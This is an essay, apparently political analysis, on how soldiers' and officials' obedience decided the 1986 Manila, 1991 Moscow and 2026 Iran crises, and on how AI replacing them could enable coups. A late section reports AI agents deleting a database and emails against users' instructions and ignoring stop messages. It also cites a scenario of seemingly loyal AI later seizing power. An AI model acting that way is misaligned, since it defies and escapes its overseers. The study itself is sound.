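Ramos told reporters that his men were "a mismatch" for Marcos's tanks and artillery, but that people power was a stronger "weapon system". The Christian Science Monitor describes two rebel officers walking up to a loyalist unit on Monday, pointing to the civilians behind them and telling the soldiers that nobody wanted to fight, after which the unit marched off to applause. If Ramos had commanded a large force of armed drones, he might have held the camp without any civilians. But loyal troops who hesitated to drive over nuns would have had no such reason to spare drones, and they would have been more willing to fight once the drones had killed some of their friends.

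A defector would also have to bring the machines over to his side. The helicopter crews had been ordered to fly, and they used that order as cover for changing sides. If Ver had been able to disable the aircraft remotely or override the pilots, they might never have reached Camp Crame. Enrile had been defence minister for most of Marcos's rule but could gather only a few hundred men on Saturday, so his title might not have given him control of an automated force.

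If he had somehow kept control of one, he could have read the speech he had already written, without needing to hide the coup plan from the public or wait for the cardinal's appeal.

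## Whether soldiers obey: Moscow in 1991 and Iran in 2026

In Manila, troops turned back or stalled when civilians stood in front of them. In Moscow in August 1991, the assault never began, although the heads of the Soviet army, police and KGB had joined the coup. In Iran in January 2026, security forces killed thousands of protesters within days, and no senior commander is known to have refused.

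### How the Moscow order failed

The plotters called themselves the State Committee on the State of Emergency. Its eight members included Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB, Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, and Boris Pugo, the interior minister. They detained Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea on 18 August and announced the next morning that they had taken over. About 4,000 soldiers entered Moscow with several hundred tanks. The KGB's counter-terrorism unit, Alpha, had surrounded Yeltsin's country house, but it had no order to arrest him. Yeltsin drove past the unit to the Russian parliament building, known as the White House.

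On 20 August Kryuchkov and Yazov had their deputies plan an attack on the building for the early hours of 21 August. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops were to clear a path through the crowd of tens of thousands, and Alpha was to storm the building. The plan needed several commanders to act at once.

Alexander Lebed, an airborne general who had taken a battalion to the White House and talked to its defenders, warned the planners that an assault would cause enormous bloodshed. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne forces, had been in touch with Yeltsin since the first morning and did not bring his men into position. Boris Gromov, the deputy interior minister, told Grachev that his troops would stay out. Alpha's officers told their commander, Viktor Karpukhin, that they would not go in. Karpukhin later took credit for the refusal, and accounts differ on how much he deserved.

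Just after midnight, three young men died as protesters tried to stop a column of armoured vehicles on a ring road near the White House. The plotters called off the assault a few hours later. That morning senior officers urged Yazov to withdraw the army from Moscow, and he agreed.

Hardly any of these commanders openly changed sides. They asked questions, reported difficulties and waited for others to move first. The clearest defector was Major Sergei Evdokimov, who put his tanks at the White House's disposal on the first day. He had ten at most, reportedly without shells. They could not have stopped an armoured division, but soldiers elsewhere could now see that a unit had changed sides and that nobody had punished it.

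They could see this because people in fairly ordinary jobs let the news out. On 19 August Yeltsin climbed onto a tank and read an appeal that called the coup illegal and asked for a general strike. The committee controlled state television, but a senior television official let the main evening news carry a report by a young journalist, Sergei Medvedev, that showed Yeltsin on the tank. Printers at the newspaper Izvestia refused to print an edition without Yeltsin's appeal, so the paper came out many hours late with the appeal in it. The radio station Ekho Moskvy returned to the air after the KGB shut it down. The White House telephones still worked, and Yeltsin's staff used them to call garrisons and regional governments.

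### Two explanations for the generals' delay

Brian Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army* (2003), emphasises officers' beliefs about their role. Soviet officers had long thought that politicians should decide who ruled the country, and recent experience had made them even warier of getting involved. Troops had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989, in Baku in 1990 and in Vilnius in January 1991. Each time, the politicians in Moscow avoided responsibility and the army took much of the blame. A general given a spoken order to clear a crowd in 1991 therefore had good reason to ask for it in writing.

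Naunihal Singh gives a colder explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of coups. He argues most officers care more about avoiding a fight with other soldiers than about who wins, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore have to look as if they have already won, and the best way is to broadcast, because that sends every garrison a public signal. The Moscow plotters did this badly. At their televised press conference, acting president Gennady Yanaev's hands visibly shook. A few hours later, the evening news showed their main opponent free and standing on one of their tanks.

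Singh's account fits Grachev, who kept his options open and became Yeltsin's defence minister the following year. It fits Alpha less well, because Alpha's officers thought they could take the building. They objected to the massacre this would require and doubted that anyone would stand by them afterwards. Seven months earlier, Alpha had lost an officer storming the television tower in Vilnius, and Gorbachev had then denied giving the order. The two motives also reinforce each other. When a few commanders hold back on principle, the coup looks less likely to succeed, which gives officers without such objections a reason to hold back too.

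Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, also issued decrees that made carrying out the committee's orders a crime, and he promised legal protection to soldiers and officials who refused. An officer who disobeyed Yazov could therefore claim to be obeying a president.

### Iran: from the bazaar to the massacres

The Iranian protests began on 28 December 2025 in Tehran's Grand Bazaar, after the currency fell to about 1.4 million rials to the dollar. The bazaar's merchants had helped bring down the Shah in 1979 and had usually supported the Islamic Republic since. Javad Heiran-Nia, an Iranian political analyst, writes that this was the first time since the revolution that they had set off widespread unrest. The protests soon reached all 31 provinces. Heiran-Nia says they took place in more than 400 cities, though another count found 210. The protesters' demands quickly moved from prices to the end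 of the regime.

President Masoud Pezeshkian, who had won the 2024 election as a reformist, first responded much as a softliner might. On 29 December he wrote that the government should listen to the protesters, and he told the interior minister to talk to their representatives. He replaced the head of the central bank and offered the poorest Iranians a small monthly payment. On 4 January, security officers reportedly raided a hospital in the western city of Ilam and beat wounded protesters. The next day, Pezeshkian ordered an investigation into events there.

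Khamenei, still the supreme leader, was meanwhile preparing to use force. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), he appointed a new deputy commander of the Revolutionary Guards on 31 December and said on 3 January that "rioters" should be "put in their place". The Guards are a military force separate from the regular army, set up after 1979 to protect the regime. On the evening of 8 January the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines as millions of people took to the streets. The next day the national security council reportedly ordered the security forces to act "without any restraint".

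The UN mission received reports of killings in at least nine provinces between 8 and 10 January. Witnesses in Tehran and two nearby cities saw security forces fire into crowds with rifles, shotguns and heavy machine guns. The forces on the streets included special police, Revolutionary Guards, plain-clothes agents and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Guards. The head of the special police said his men had used no firearms against protesters. By September the mission had concluded that killings took place "on a massive scale in all provinces", according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

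The number of dead remains uncertain:

| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, an Iranian state body | 21 January | 3,117 |
| Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), based in the US | 18 January | 3,919 confirmed, 8,949 under verification |
| HRANA | 5 February | 7,015 confirmed, 11,744 under review |
| Local health officials, quoted in the press | Late January | 30,000 to 36,500 |
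| International Centre for Human Rights | 20 January | At least 43,000 |

The official figure includes members of the security forces and divides the dead into 2,427 "martyrs" and 690 "terrorists" and "rioters". *Brutal suppression of protests in Iran* (Strachota, 2026) gives a moderate estimate of about 13,000 protesters killed, close to the sum of HRANA's two January figures. Some of the cases HRANA was still verifying may have turned out to be duplicates, but its confirmed number nearly doubled within three weeks. *About the unravelling of Iran's social contract* (Azizi and van Veen, 2026) gives a range of roughly 5,000 to 20,000. UN Geneva (2026) reported that the communications cut had prevented anyone from verifying estimates in the tens of thousands. Even the government's count is about three times the estimated toll of Iran's deadliest earlier protests, in 2019 and 2020.

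### Nobody broke away

Heiran-Nia saw no officials or officers visibly break with the regime. *Is Iran at a Tipping Point?*, from the British defence institute RUSI, found "few credible indicators of high-level defections" and little sign that the government had needed the Guards' most elite units. The regular army, which is separate from the Guards, declared its support for the government and protected official buildings. The blackout would have hidden small refusals, and some police and soldiers reportedly joined the protesters. But a general or minister who changed sides would have wanted people to know, and none had come forward by the time the phones worked again.

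Pezeshkian also stayed with the regime. He said those who had attacked Iran in June 2025, meaning Israel and the United States, were trying to escalate the unrest. Habibpour and Grewal (2026), in *Iran's Massacres Will Haunt the Regime*, write that he in effect branded the protesters as terrorists, while Khatami blamed a foreign plot. Pezeshkian apologised to the nation on 11 February. By then, despite his loyalty, the authorities had begun arresting reformist activists, including people close to him.

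Like Khatami before him, he did not command the armed forces, so he could not have ordered the shooting to stop. He could have resigned, or told officers publicly, as Yeltsin had, that their orders were unlawful. It is unclear whether anyone would have listened. Yeltsin had a parliament, a building and a crowd that had come to defend him, while many of the Iranians in the streets had given up on reformists, including the president they had elected.

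### The regime after the crackdown

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him on 8 March and has not appeared in public since. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that Mojtaba missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral in July and did not send even a written message. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reported that the strike that killed his father also injured him, and that he now communicates in writing or through deputies. In August, Mojtaba put Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, in charge of the Supreme National Security Council.

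Rezaei has since appointed conservatives to oversee energy, food security and infrastructure, which Pezeshkian's civilian government used to run. On 5 December, CIA director John Ratcliffe said the Guards "are calling the shots" and suggested they could remove the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei. Stephen (2026), in *'They are calling the shots'*, notes that Ratcliffe gave no evidence and that Khamenei may instead be using trusted military men to strengthen his own position. Hardliners have gained power in either case.

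The regime has so far survived a mass uprising, a war and the killing of its leader, and its repression has continued. By September the authorities had executed at least 29 men over the protests, and the UN mission warned that more than 70 others were at imminent risk of execution. Students protested again in February, and another wave of demonstrations began on 17 November. Later that month truck drivers in 18 cities stopped work over freight rates, their union said in Iran International's *Iranian truckers' strike spreads to more cities on fifth day, union says* (2026).

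### Why Iranian forces obeyed

The soldiers on Moscow's streets mostly came from an ordinary army, and their commanders had other careers to think about. Iran's rulers had spent decades building forces for this kind of emergency. The Revolutionary Guards and the Basij recruit partly for ideological commitment. The Guards also have large business interests in energy and construction, so many of their officers would lose an income as well as a command if the regime fell. Giustozzi's *Not on the brink* identifies the regular army as more likely to split because it has never been as loyal as the Guards. Apparently for this reason, the government assigned the army to protect buildings and left most of the killing to other forces.

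The government also presented the uprising as a continuation of the June war. Soldiers who would hesitate to shoot a shopkeeper may be less reluctant to shoot someone they believe works for Israel. Some protesters were violent, and estimates of security personnel killed range from 200 to about 500, which would have made the official story easier to believe. The plotters in Moscow had no comparable story, because the people outside the White House were defending a Russian president whom many of the soldiers had been able to vote for two months earlier.

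Iranian officers also had much more to fear from defeat. Many had taken part in crushing the protests of 2022, in which hundreds died, and those who fired in January shared responsibility for something far worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer loses 10 points for ending up on the losing side and nothing for ending up on the winning side. The officer does better by obeying if the government's chance of surviving is above 50%. Now suppose the officer has killed protesters before, and that a new government would punish this with a loss of 6 points even if the officer had changed sides. Obeying is then better if the government's chance is above 29%. If its real chance is 40%, an officer who has killed protesters does better by continuing to shoot, while one who hasn't does better by defecting.

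A believable pardon would bring the threshold back to 50%. Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of the last Shah, offered a pardon. According to Habibpour and Grewal, he promised that police and Guards who had kept out of the repression could continue to serve. But he was in the United States, held no office and commanded no troops. His offer also excluded anyone who had already fired on a crowd, which was a large group after 9 January. No insider made a better offer. Habibpour and Grewal think that after the massacres the protesters would not trust anyone in the regime to govern. If so, an insider's promise of protection would have been worth little.

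By Singh's reasoning, an officer also needs to see another possible winner. Yeltsin was an obvious one because he held office and officers knew where to find him. In Iran the protests had no agreed leader inside the country. Many protesters invoked Pahlavi's name, but many republicans, leftists and members of ethnic minorities did not want him. Soviet officers had also been able to see on television that their colleagues were hesitating, whereas the blackout in Iran meant that a colonel in Isfahan who was thinking of refusing orders could not find out whether anyone in Tehran had refused.

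### Conscripts, volunteers and mass uprisings

Researchers generally expect conscripts to be less willing than volunteers to shoot at crowds. Zoltan Barany makes this argument in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), which compares armies in uprisings from Iran in 1979 to the Arab revolts of 2011. Conscripts come from the whole population, expect to return to civilian life and have no military career to protect, while volunteers chose to join the military and usually depend on it for their living.

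Moscow only partly supports this. Evdokimov's tank crews were largely conscripts, but Alpha consisted of hand-picked professional officers, and its refusal did more to stop the assault than theirs did. Iran also has conscripts. The London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies has counted about 220,000 of them in a regular army of 350,000, and others serve in the police and the Guards. A ruler can keep conscription and still choose which units to send out to shoot.

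Desertion alone shrinks an army slowly, as Iran's revolution of 1979 shows. By that January, soldiers were deserting the Shah's forces at an estimated 500 to 1,000 a day. Even at the higher rate, a force of roughly 400,000 would have lost only 30,000 men in a month. The regime collapsed in February, when part of the air force mutinied and the high command declared the armed forces neutral. Syria lost a much larger share of its army after 2011. The London institute estimated that by 2013 desertion, defection and casualties had cut it to about half its pre-war strength. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024 by relying on a few loyal units and on help from Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah.

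The best-known figures on mass uprisings come from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which examined 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Members of the security forces defected in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns, so defection was common but not essential. Some defections may also have been a result of a campaign's success rather than a cause, since soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing.

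Chenoweth later pointed out that hardly any government had survived a campaign that brought 3.5% of the population into the streets at its peak. The known exceptions were Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. A European diplomat estimated that 5 million people protested in Iran on 9 January, which would be more than 5% of its roughly 90 million people. The estimate is uncertain and the protests were not entirely peaceful, so Iran may not count as another exception. But Bahrain's rulers had staffed their police heavily with foreigners, and Strachota cites reports that Iran similarly brought in up to 5,000 Shia militia fighters from Iraq, few of whom would have had relatives in an Iranian crowd.

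### Did AI help Iran's rulers?

Iran was using digital surveillance before the uprising. In March 2025 UN investigators condemned what UN News' *Iran protests* (2025) called "online, app-based repression". One app, Nazer, let police and approved members of the public report women in vehicles who were not wearing headscarves. The authorities had also tried out drones and facial recognition to enforce the dress code.

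Evidence that the same tools guided the January crackdown is lacking. The UN mission's account of the shootings describes men with guns. Strachota, Heiran-Nia, RUSI, and Azizi and van Veen attribute the regime's survival to loyal forces, extreme violence and the communications cut, and none mentions AI. Software may have helped identify some of the more than 50,000 people the authorities are thought to have arrested by mid-February, but if so, only after the shooting had cleared the streets. Cutting off the internet also deprives a government of much of the online conversation that monitoring software scans.

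### Where machines would have made a difference

Iran's rulers had enough people willing to kill for them, so armed machines would have added little in January 2026. The Moscow plotters had weapons and formal authority but lacked a few hundred men willing to storm the White House. Armed robots that obeyed Kryuchkov might have taken it on the night of 20 August. Machines therefore add most when soldiers' loyalty is in doubt, but the ruler may then also doubt the people who would operate the machines.

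The machines might have secured the generals' obedience without attacking. Grachev and Gromov waited because each could see that the assault depended on others who were also waiting. If they had believed that an automated force would take the building by morning whatever they did, they would have expected the plotters to win, and by Singh's reasoning both should have hurried to help. In the invented example, an officer with clean hands refuses when the government has a 40% chance of surviving, but obeys if machines raise that chance to 60%.

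Software could also have helped keep Yeltsin's appeal from the public. Medvedev's report reached the whole Soviet Union because an official who watched it decided to let it run. An automated system that checked every broadcast against the committee's instructions would probably have caught the footage of Yeltsin on a tank denouncing the coup. Izvestia's printers could refuse because the paper needed them, whereas a news website depends less on such workers. Iran's government shut down the whole network, at great cost to an economy already in crisis. A filter that blocked only news of the protests and of defections would cost the economy less to keep running.

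AI would have helped Pezeshkian much less. He already knew what the protesters wanted, and he had no force, human or automated, under his command. He would have had to ask officers to obey him instead of Khamenei and find some who were willing.

A government that relies on people to kill for it also becomes beholden to them. If Ratcliffe is right, the Guards who saved the Islamic Republic in January can now dismiss its supreme leader. Brazil's generals had a similar experience with the intelligence service they built. A ruler with machines that could reliably do the killing could refuse a Guards commander who asked for the energy ministry. A supreme leader might therefore want such machines even while every soldier still obeys.

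## AI in place of officials and soldiers: the 2025 AI coup scenario

In April 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers a ruler who could do without soldiers and officials altogether.

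The argument starts from the dependence that Iran's rulers and the Moscow plotters both faced. Even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and a large workforce to produce wealth. Because they have to earn and keep these people's loyalty, power spreads through society. But whoever sets up an AI workforce could make it put one person's orders first. Strikes and civil disobedience might then fail, because AI could do the work of anyone who walked out. The new ruler could even replace the people who had helped with the coup with AI.

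Leaders might want such a workforce for ordinary reasons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president puts AI into every part of the executive branch and requires it to prioritize presidential directives, with minimal checks on their legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let the plan go ahead. The president may just want policies carried out faster. In another scenario, a military facing a dangerous foreign rival buys robots in a hurry and never settles whether they should follow the law or the head of state when the two conflict.

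All of this requires AI far beyond anything that existed when the three wrote. They had in mind systems that outdo the best human experts in fields such as strategy, public administration and weapons development, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. They noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought such systems plausible within five or ten years. Governments and armies would also have to adopt them widely. AI has since come much closer to this standard in desk work than in physical work, so governments will probably try replacing civil servants before they try replacing soldiers.

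### Two checks on a government

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues raise a similar worry that doesn't depend on a coup. They expect governments to drift away from their citizens' interests as AI takes over more of the work that citizens do. In their account, soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways, both of which automation weakens. The government can't antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or let somebody else do so. They can also refuse particular orders, alone or as whole units.

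The Shah's generals used the first check in 1979, when they declared the army neutral and let the revolution win. The Soviet commanders who stalled in August 1991 used the second. The two checks affect a softliner differently. Refusal mostly protects the people soldiers are ordered to shoot, who are often the softliner's allies. Hardliners also have the power to overthrow a government, and that power makes O'Donnell and Schmitter's "coup poker" dangerous. A softliner president whose army could not stage a coup would be freer to open the regime and would need a crowd's protection less.

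Replacing officials and soldiers with AI could appeal to any kind of ruler. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI systems, if their owners can control them, don't take bribes, build independent power bases or challenge authority out of conviction.

Heather Roff made a related argument in 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She started from a theory that leaders stay in office by rewarding a "winning coalition", the supporters whose backing they need. A leader who could automate surveillance and violence would have fewer people to reward and could intimidate the others. Roff anticipated the objection that leaders will always need institutions, and that the people in them will always want something. She replied that every system of repression so far has relied on human beings, so past experience can't rule out one that does not. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that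 such a system would work.

### Twenty commanders or two operators

Suppose that an order to clear a square needs 20 commanders, each of whom independently complies with probability 0.9. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If machines do most of the work and the order needs only two operators, each as likely to comply as a commander, the chance rises to 0.9^2, or 81%, because fewer people could refuse.

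The 12% figure applies only if a single refusal is enough to stop the operation, which was roughly true of the plan to storm the White House in Moscow. A ruler with troops to spare can tolerate some refusals. If the operation needs any 16 of the 20 commanders, the order succeeds about 96% of the time without any machines. Keeping extra units is an old and fairly cheap alternative to automation.

The assumption that people decide independently is much less realistic. Officers face Przeworski's counting problem, so they watch each other, as Grachev and Gromov did in Moscow. In the extreme case, all 20 commanders follow the same lead. Each still complies with probability 0.9, but they all comply or all refuse together, so the order now succeeds 90% of the time, and replacing them with two operators does not improve the ruler's chances.

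A case in between is probably more realistic. Suppose that on 80% of days the regime looks secure and each person complies with probability 0.99, while on the other 20% it looks shaky and the probability falls to 0.54. The average probability of compliance is still 0.9.

| How people decide | All 20 commanders comply | Both operators comply |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12% | 81% |
| Everyone follows the same lead | 90% | 90% |
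| Shared mood, secure day | 82% | 98% |
| Shared mood, shaky day | Almost never | 29% |
| Shared mood, all days together | 65% | 84% |

Averaged over all days, automation helps the ruler much less here than in the independent case. But a softliner is most likely to challenge the hardliners on a shaky day, when automation raises the order's chance of success from almost zero to 29%.

Real operators might comply more often than these numbers imply. A ruler can choose two people more carefully than 20, pay them more and have someone stand behind them. If that raised each operator's probability of complying to 0.99, both would comply 98% of the time. Two people in a control room also have fewer colleagues whose example might encourage them to refuse. In Manila, Balbas stalled after seeing the Marines turn back and the helicopters change sides, but an operator with one colleague in the room might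 see no one hesitate.

### AI in government offices by late 2026

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties, has published an unusually ambitious plan for AI-run administration, in which AI handles government work such as payments, licensing, taxation and record-keeping with few officials. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that AI agents would take over half of government sectors, services and operations within two years. According to News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026), the agents will carry out routine tasks and make decisions with minimal human intervention. The government will also assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, which would make it hard for a cautious department head to resist.

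In May the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support (Dubai Media Office). On 25 November the cabinet approved a wider strategy and a shared platform called FedAI. The targets include halving the time government operations take and training 80,000 federal employees in AI (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*).

It is unclear how much officials will still decide. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". Yet an official cited in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) described the approach as "Human leads, AI enables". The government intends to train 80,000 people, so it presumably expects to keep most of them for now. It will be some time before anyone can say whether it has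 met its targets.

Other governments are moving in the same direction. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that answer questions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the limits rather than directing each step. The group's officials think the technology is developing faster than the safeguards for it.

The United States has automated a lot of routine contact with the public. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports, from the agency's own figures, that automated call routing and voice recognition handled 40% of calls to its national number. These systems are closer to an advanced telephone menu than to AI officials, and field offices still served nearly 30 million visitors.

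The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is a better guide to what happens when an agency loses staff. It cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds* (CBS News) reported that audits brought in $3.5 billion less that fiscal year. *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had needed to hire over 2,000 people by June 2026. *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026) put the year's hires at more than 4,000 by October, with total headcount mostly unchanged.

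The IRS cuts provide little evidence about what AI agents could do, because they were not an experiment in replacing people with AI. But they show the harm of dismissing officials before anything else can do their jobs. A ruler who made similar cuts to a police force or a border guard might not have a year to hire replacements.

### Machines that use force

Armed forces don't publicize their most autonomous weapons, so public accounts probably lag behind what exists. Some of the best accounts come from the war in Ukraine. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions north of Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, though soldiers steered them remotely. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal that three people could run a drone mission that would otherwise need nine. The soldiers chose the target area, and the software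 decided which drone would drop its bomb and when.

If each of those soldiers complied independently with probability 0.9, reducing the crew from nine to three would raise the chance that all complied from 39% to 73%. But the crew also depends on other people to build the drones, charge the batteries, repair the radios and find the targets. The US Air Force estimated in 2011 that it took about 168 people to keep one Predator, a much larger drone, in the air for 24 hours. Most of them never touched the controls, but many could have stopped the flight by not coming to work.

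Police work is harder to automate than an attack on a trench. In some American cities, police drones take off from rooftop docks when an emergency call comes in, and a pilot at headquarters supervises them. The drones can find a suspect and film a crowd, but officers still have to make the arrest, search the flat and guard the cell. A regime that wanted to repeat Iran's mass arrests of early 2026 would need many thousands of people for those jobs, even if drones had cleared the streets.

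An automated security force, with few or no people in the chain of command, is therefore closer to feasible for surveillance and killing at a distance than for controlling a city day after day. This matters to factions because a struggle inside a regime may last only a few days. The Moscow plotters needed to take one building by morning. The winner would still need police officers and tax collectors afterwards, but by then a frightened garrison commander might already have chosen a side.

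### Which faction gets the machines

The dominant faction will usually get AI systems that can replace officials first, because it runs the ministries. Forethought notes that government employees can now use their discretion, refuse an order or report it. It adds that replacing them would be especially worrying in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. Cheap AI labour would also let leaders use legal powers that they now lack the staff to use. A tax office that can audit only a few companies each year could, with enough AI auditors, audit every company that gives money to the president's rival, and every audit might be legal.

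A softliner in office would also benefit. If AI had run the ministries, Gorbachev might not have needed the miners to force out obstructive local officials. De Klerk could have worried less about civil servants' pensions, though he would still have needed white voters.

A rival outside the top office has two ways to gain. One is to control the systems of a particular ministry or military unit. A finance minister whose department ran on its own AI could pay friends on time and delay enemies' salaries without persuading any clerks. But the minister would keep that control only while in the post. In Iran, Rezaei has already put conservatives in charge of work that Pezeshkian's civilian government used to run, and if AI ran the ministries, such a transfer might take little more than changing passwords. A minister would have even less control on a shared platform, because whoever runs the platform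 can overrule the department. The UAE wants to host at least 90% of its government AI systems on secure government infrastructure, which is a sensible precaution against foreign spies but would also make an independent ministry harder to sustain.

The other way is to inherit the systems by taking office. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models what happens when one government builds an AI-run administration and a successor with different aims takes it over. The model has three stages:

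1. Laws and long-term investment set the safeguards.
2. Under pressure to modernise, institutions decide how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the rules for checking its decisions.
3. A new leader inherits the result. With probability δ this leader is an autocrat, who weighs the gains from abusing the system against the risk of detection and reversal.

Because laws are incomplete, officials have to turn them into tests that either pass an action or flag it for review. Honest governments need these tests to be stable and to leave records, but stable tests are easier to learn. A leader who wants to turn a human-staffed regulator against opponents has to persuade many officials to bend the rules and give matching excuses, and any of them might leak the plan. If the leader inherits an AI review system instead, there are far fewer people to persuade, and the leader can find out which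 requests the tests will pass. Peterson concludes that once safeguards deter the most blatant violations, further reforms that add both auditing and standardisation can make the danger worse.

Peterson is mainly concerned with democracies that elect someone hostile to democracy. In an authoritarian regime, a softliner could also benefit from inheriting an AI administration, because it would have no loyalties to the previous leadership. By contrast, the civilians who took power in Brazil in 1985 inherited an intelligence service full of the old regime's officers. But a softliner has to reach office first, and popular allies usually help at that stage. A hardliner who later removed the softliner would inherit the same obedient administration.

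That makes any coup against the person at the top more consequential. The Moscow plotters had Gorbachev in custody but still needed other people to obey them. If the Soviet state had run on AI systems that took instructions from the president's office, capturing that office might have been enough. Hardliners plotting against a softliner president also have a better chance if they need only two operators to comply instead of 20 commanders.

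The leader's own supporters also have reasons to resist automation. If Forethought is right that a new ruler could discard even close allies, then generals who help automate the army are helping to make themselves unnecessary. Ministers and commanders who foresee this may insist on keeping people in the chain of command, or at least on controlling their own systems. Their self-interest could delay full automation for longer than public protest would, although each of them may welcome the replacement of the others' staff.

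### Staff that ignore instructions

The coup scenario depends on AI staff doing what their ruler wants, and AI agents don't always do so. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent running on the OpenClaw software to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting them and ignored messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to shut it down. Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction while compressing a long record of its work.

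Both were small accidents, and the Replit customer recovered his data, but they should still worry a ruler who is thinking of giving an agent control of a police force. Protesters can take less comfort from them, because an agent that loses an instruction to wait could open fire without orders as easily as it could fail to fire. A soldier who refuses to shoot usually has a reason that a softliner can appeal to, whereas a software fault can occur regardless of who is protesting.

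Copies of one model are also likely to fail in the same way, so twenty units running the same software resemble the commanders who all follow one lead. They will very likely all work, but there is a small chance that they all fail at once, possibly during an uprising. Forethought considers an even worse outcome for the ruler, in which AI systems that had only seemed loyal help with a coup and later take power themselves. The companies or states that build, host or update the systems may also train them to refuse certain orders, which would give outsiders some influence over what the regime can do.

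Better engineering may reduce the accidents, and some rulers will accept the risk anyway. A president who expects to lose office within a week may prefer an AI force that goes wrong one time in ten to an army that has already stopped obeying him.

### The people who lose their jobs

Citizens whom a government no longer needs may also become more hostile to it. They would have less to lose from a revolt, and some would have skills useful in one. In May 2003 the American occupation authority in Iraq disbanded the army, which put roughly 400,000 men out of work. Many of them kept their weapons, and some joined the insurgency. The comparison is imperfect, since a foreign invader dismissed the soldiers and had no machines to replace them. But a government that sacks its police gives any rival angry recruits who know how the police work.

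But anger does not restore the leverage people had as soldiers or officials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced enough AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on the government. Roff thought that if people eventually rose up against automated repression, they could win or lose, depending on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology. A ruler is probably in most danger midway through the change, when dismissed officers still remember their contacts and the machines still break down. A cautious ruler would pay redundant soldiers to stay at home. An oil state could probably afford this, but a government in Iran's economic condition might not be able to.

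Partial automation creates a different problem for the ruler, because it gives each of the remaining people more power to block an order. One commander can't block an order if the ruler has 20 and can spare four, but either of two operators can if the ruler has no replacements. The operators may realise this and ask for rewards like those Iran's Revolutionary Guards have enjoyed. Technicians who can disable the system have similar power, even if nobody ever orders them to shoot.

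An unsigned reader's comment beneath Roff's article at Duck of Minerva suggests that a ruler could have remote operators work in a few central places, where digital records would show what each one did and a few armed loyalists could guard many unarmed operators. The ruler would then depend on the guards, but a few dozen guards are easier to keep happy than an army.

A softliner would also find it hard to reach the operators of an automated force. General Tadiar met old friends in the crowd on EDSA, but these operators might sit in a guarded building in another city, with no crowd outside and no phone the softliner could call.

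## Protest as a signal: Leipzig in 1989 and AI monitoring in China

A crowd can help a factional rival without going near the people who guard the regime. In October 1989, demonstrators in Leipzig helped bring down Erich Honecker, the leader of East Germany, who was about 150 kilometres away in Berlin, partly by showing all his colleagues at once how weak his position had become.

### The Monday demonstrations

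Honecker led the Socialist Unity Party, which had governed East Germany since 1949. As Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, 500,000 people revolted in June 1953, the regime violently suppressed the revolt, and mass demonstrations were unheard of for the next 36 years.

Two things unsettled East Germany in 1989. In May, citizens' groups watched the counting of the local elections and found more votes against the party's list than the official result showed. Egon Krenz, who announced that result (98.95% in favour), was also in charge of security on the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Then, from September, tens of thousands of people left for West Germany, many of them through Hungary.

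In Leipzig, people began marching through the centre after Monday evening prayers at the Church of St Nicholas. On 26 September Honecker secretly ordered security forces to stop any "riots" from the outset. Up to 20,000 people marched on 2 October, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 2, 1989*, and police met them with shields, batons and dogs. On 7 October, while Honecker celebrated East Germany's fortieth anniversary with Gorbachev, police beat and arrested demonstrators in Berlin, Dresden and other cities.

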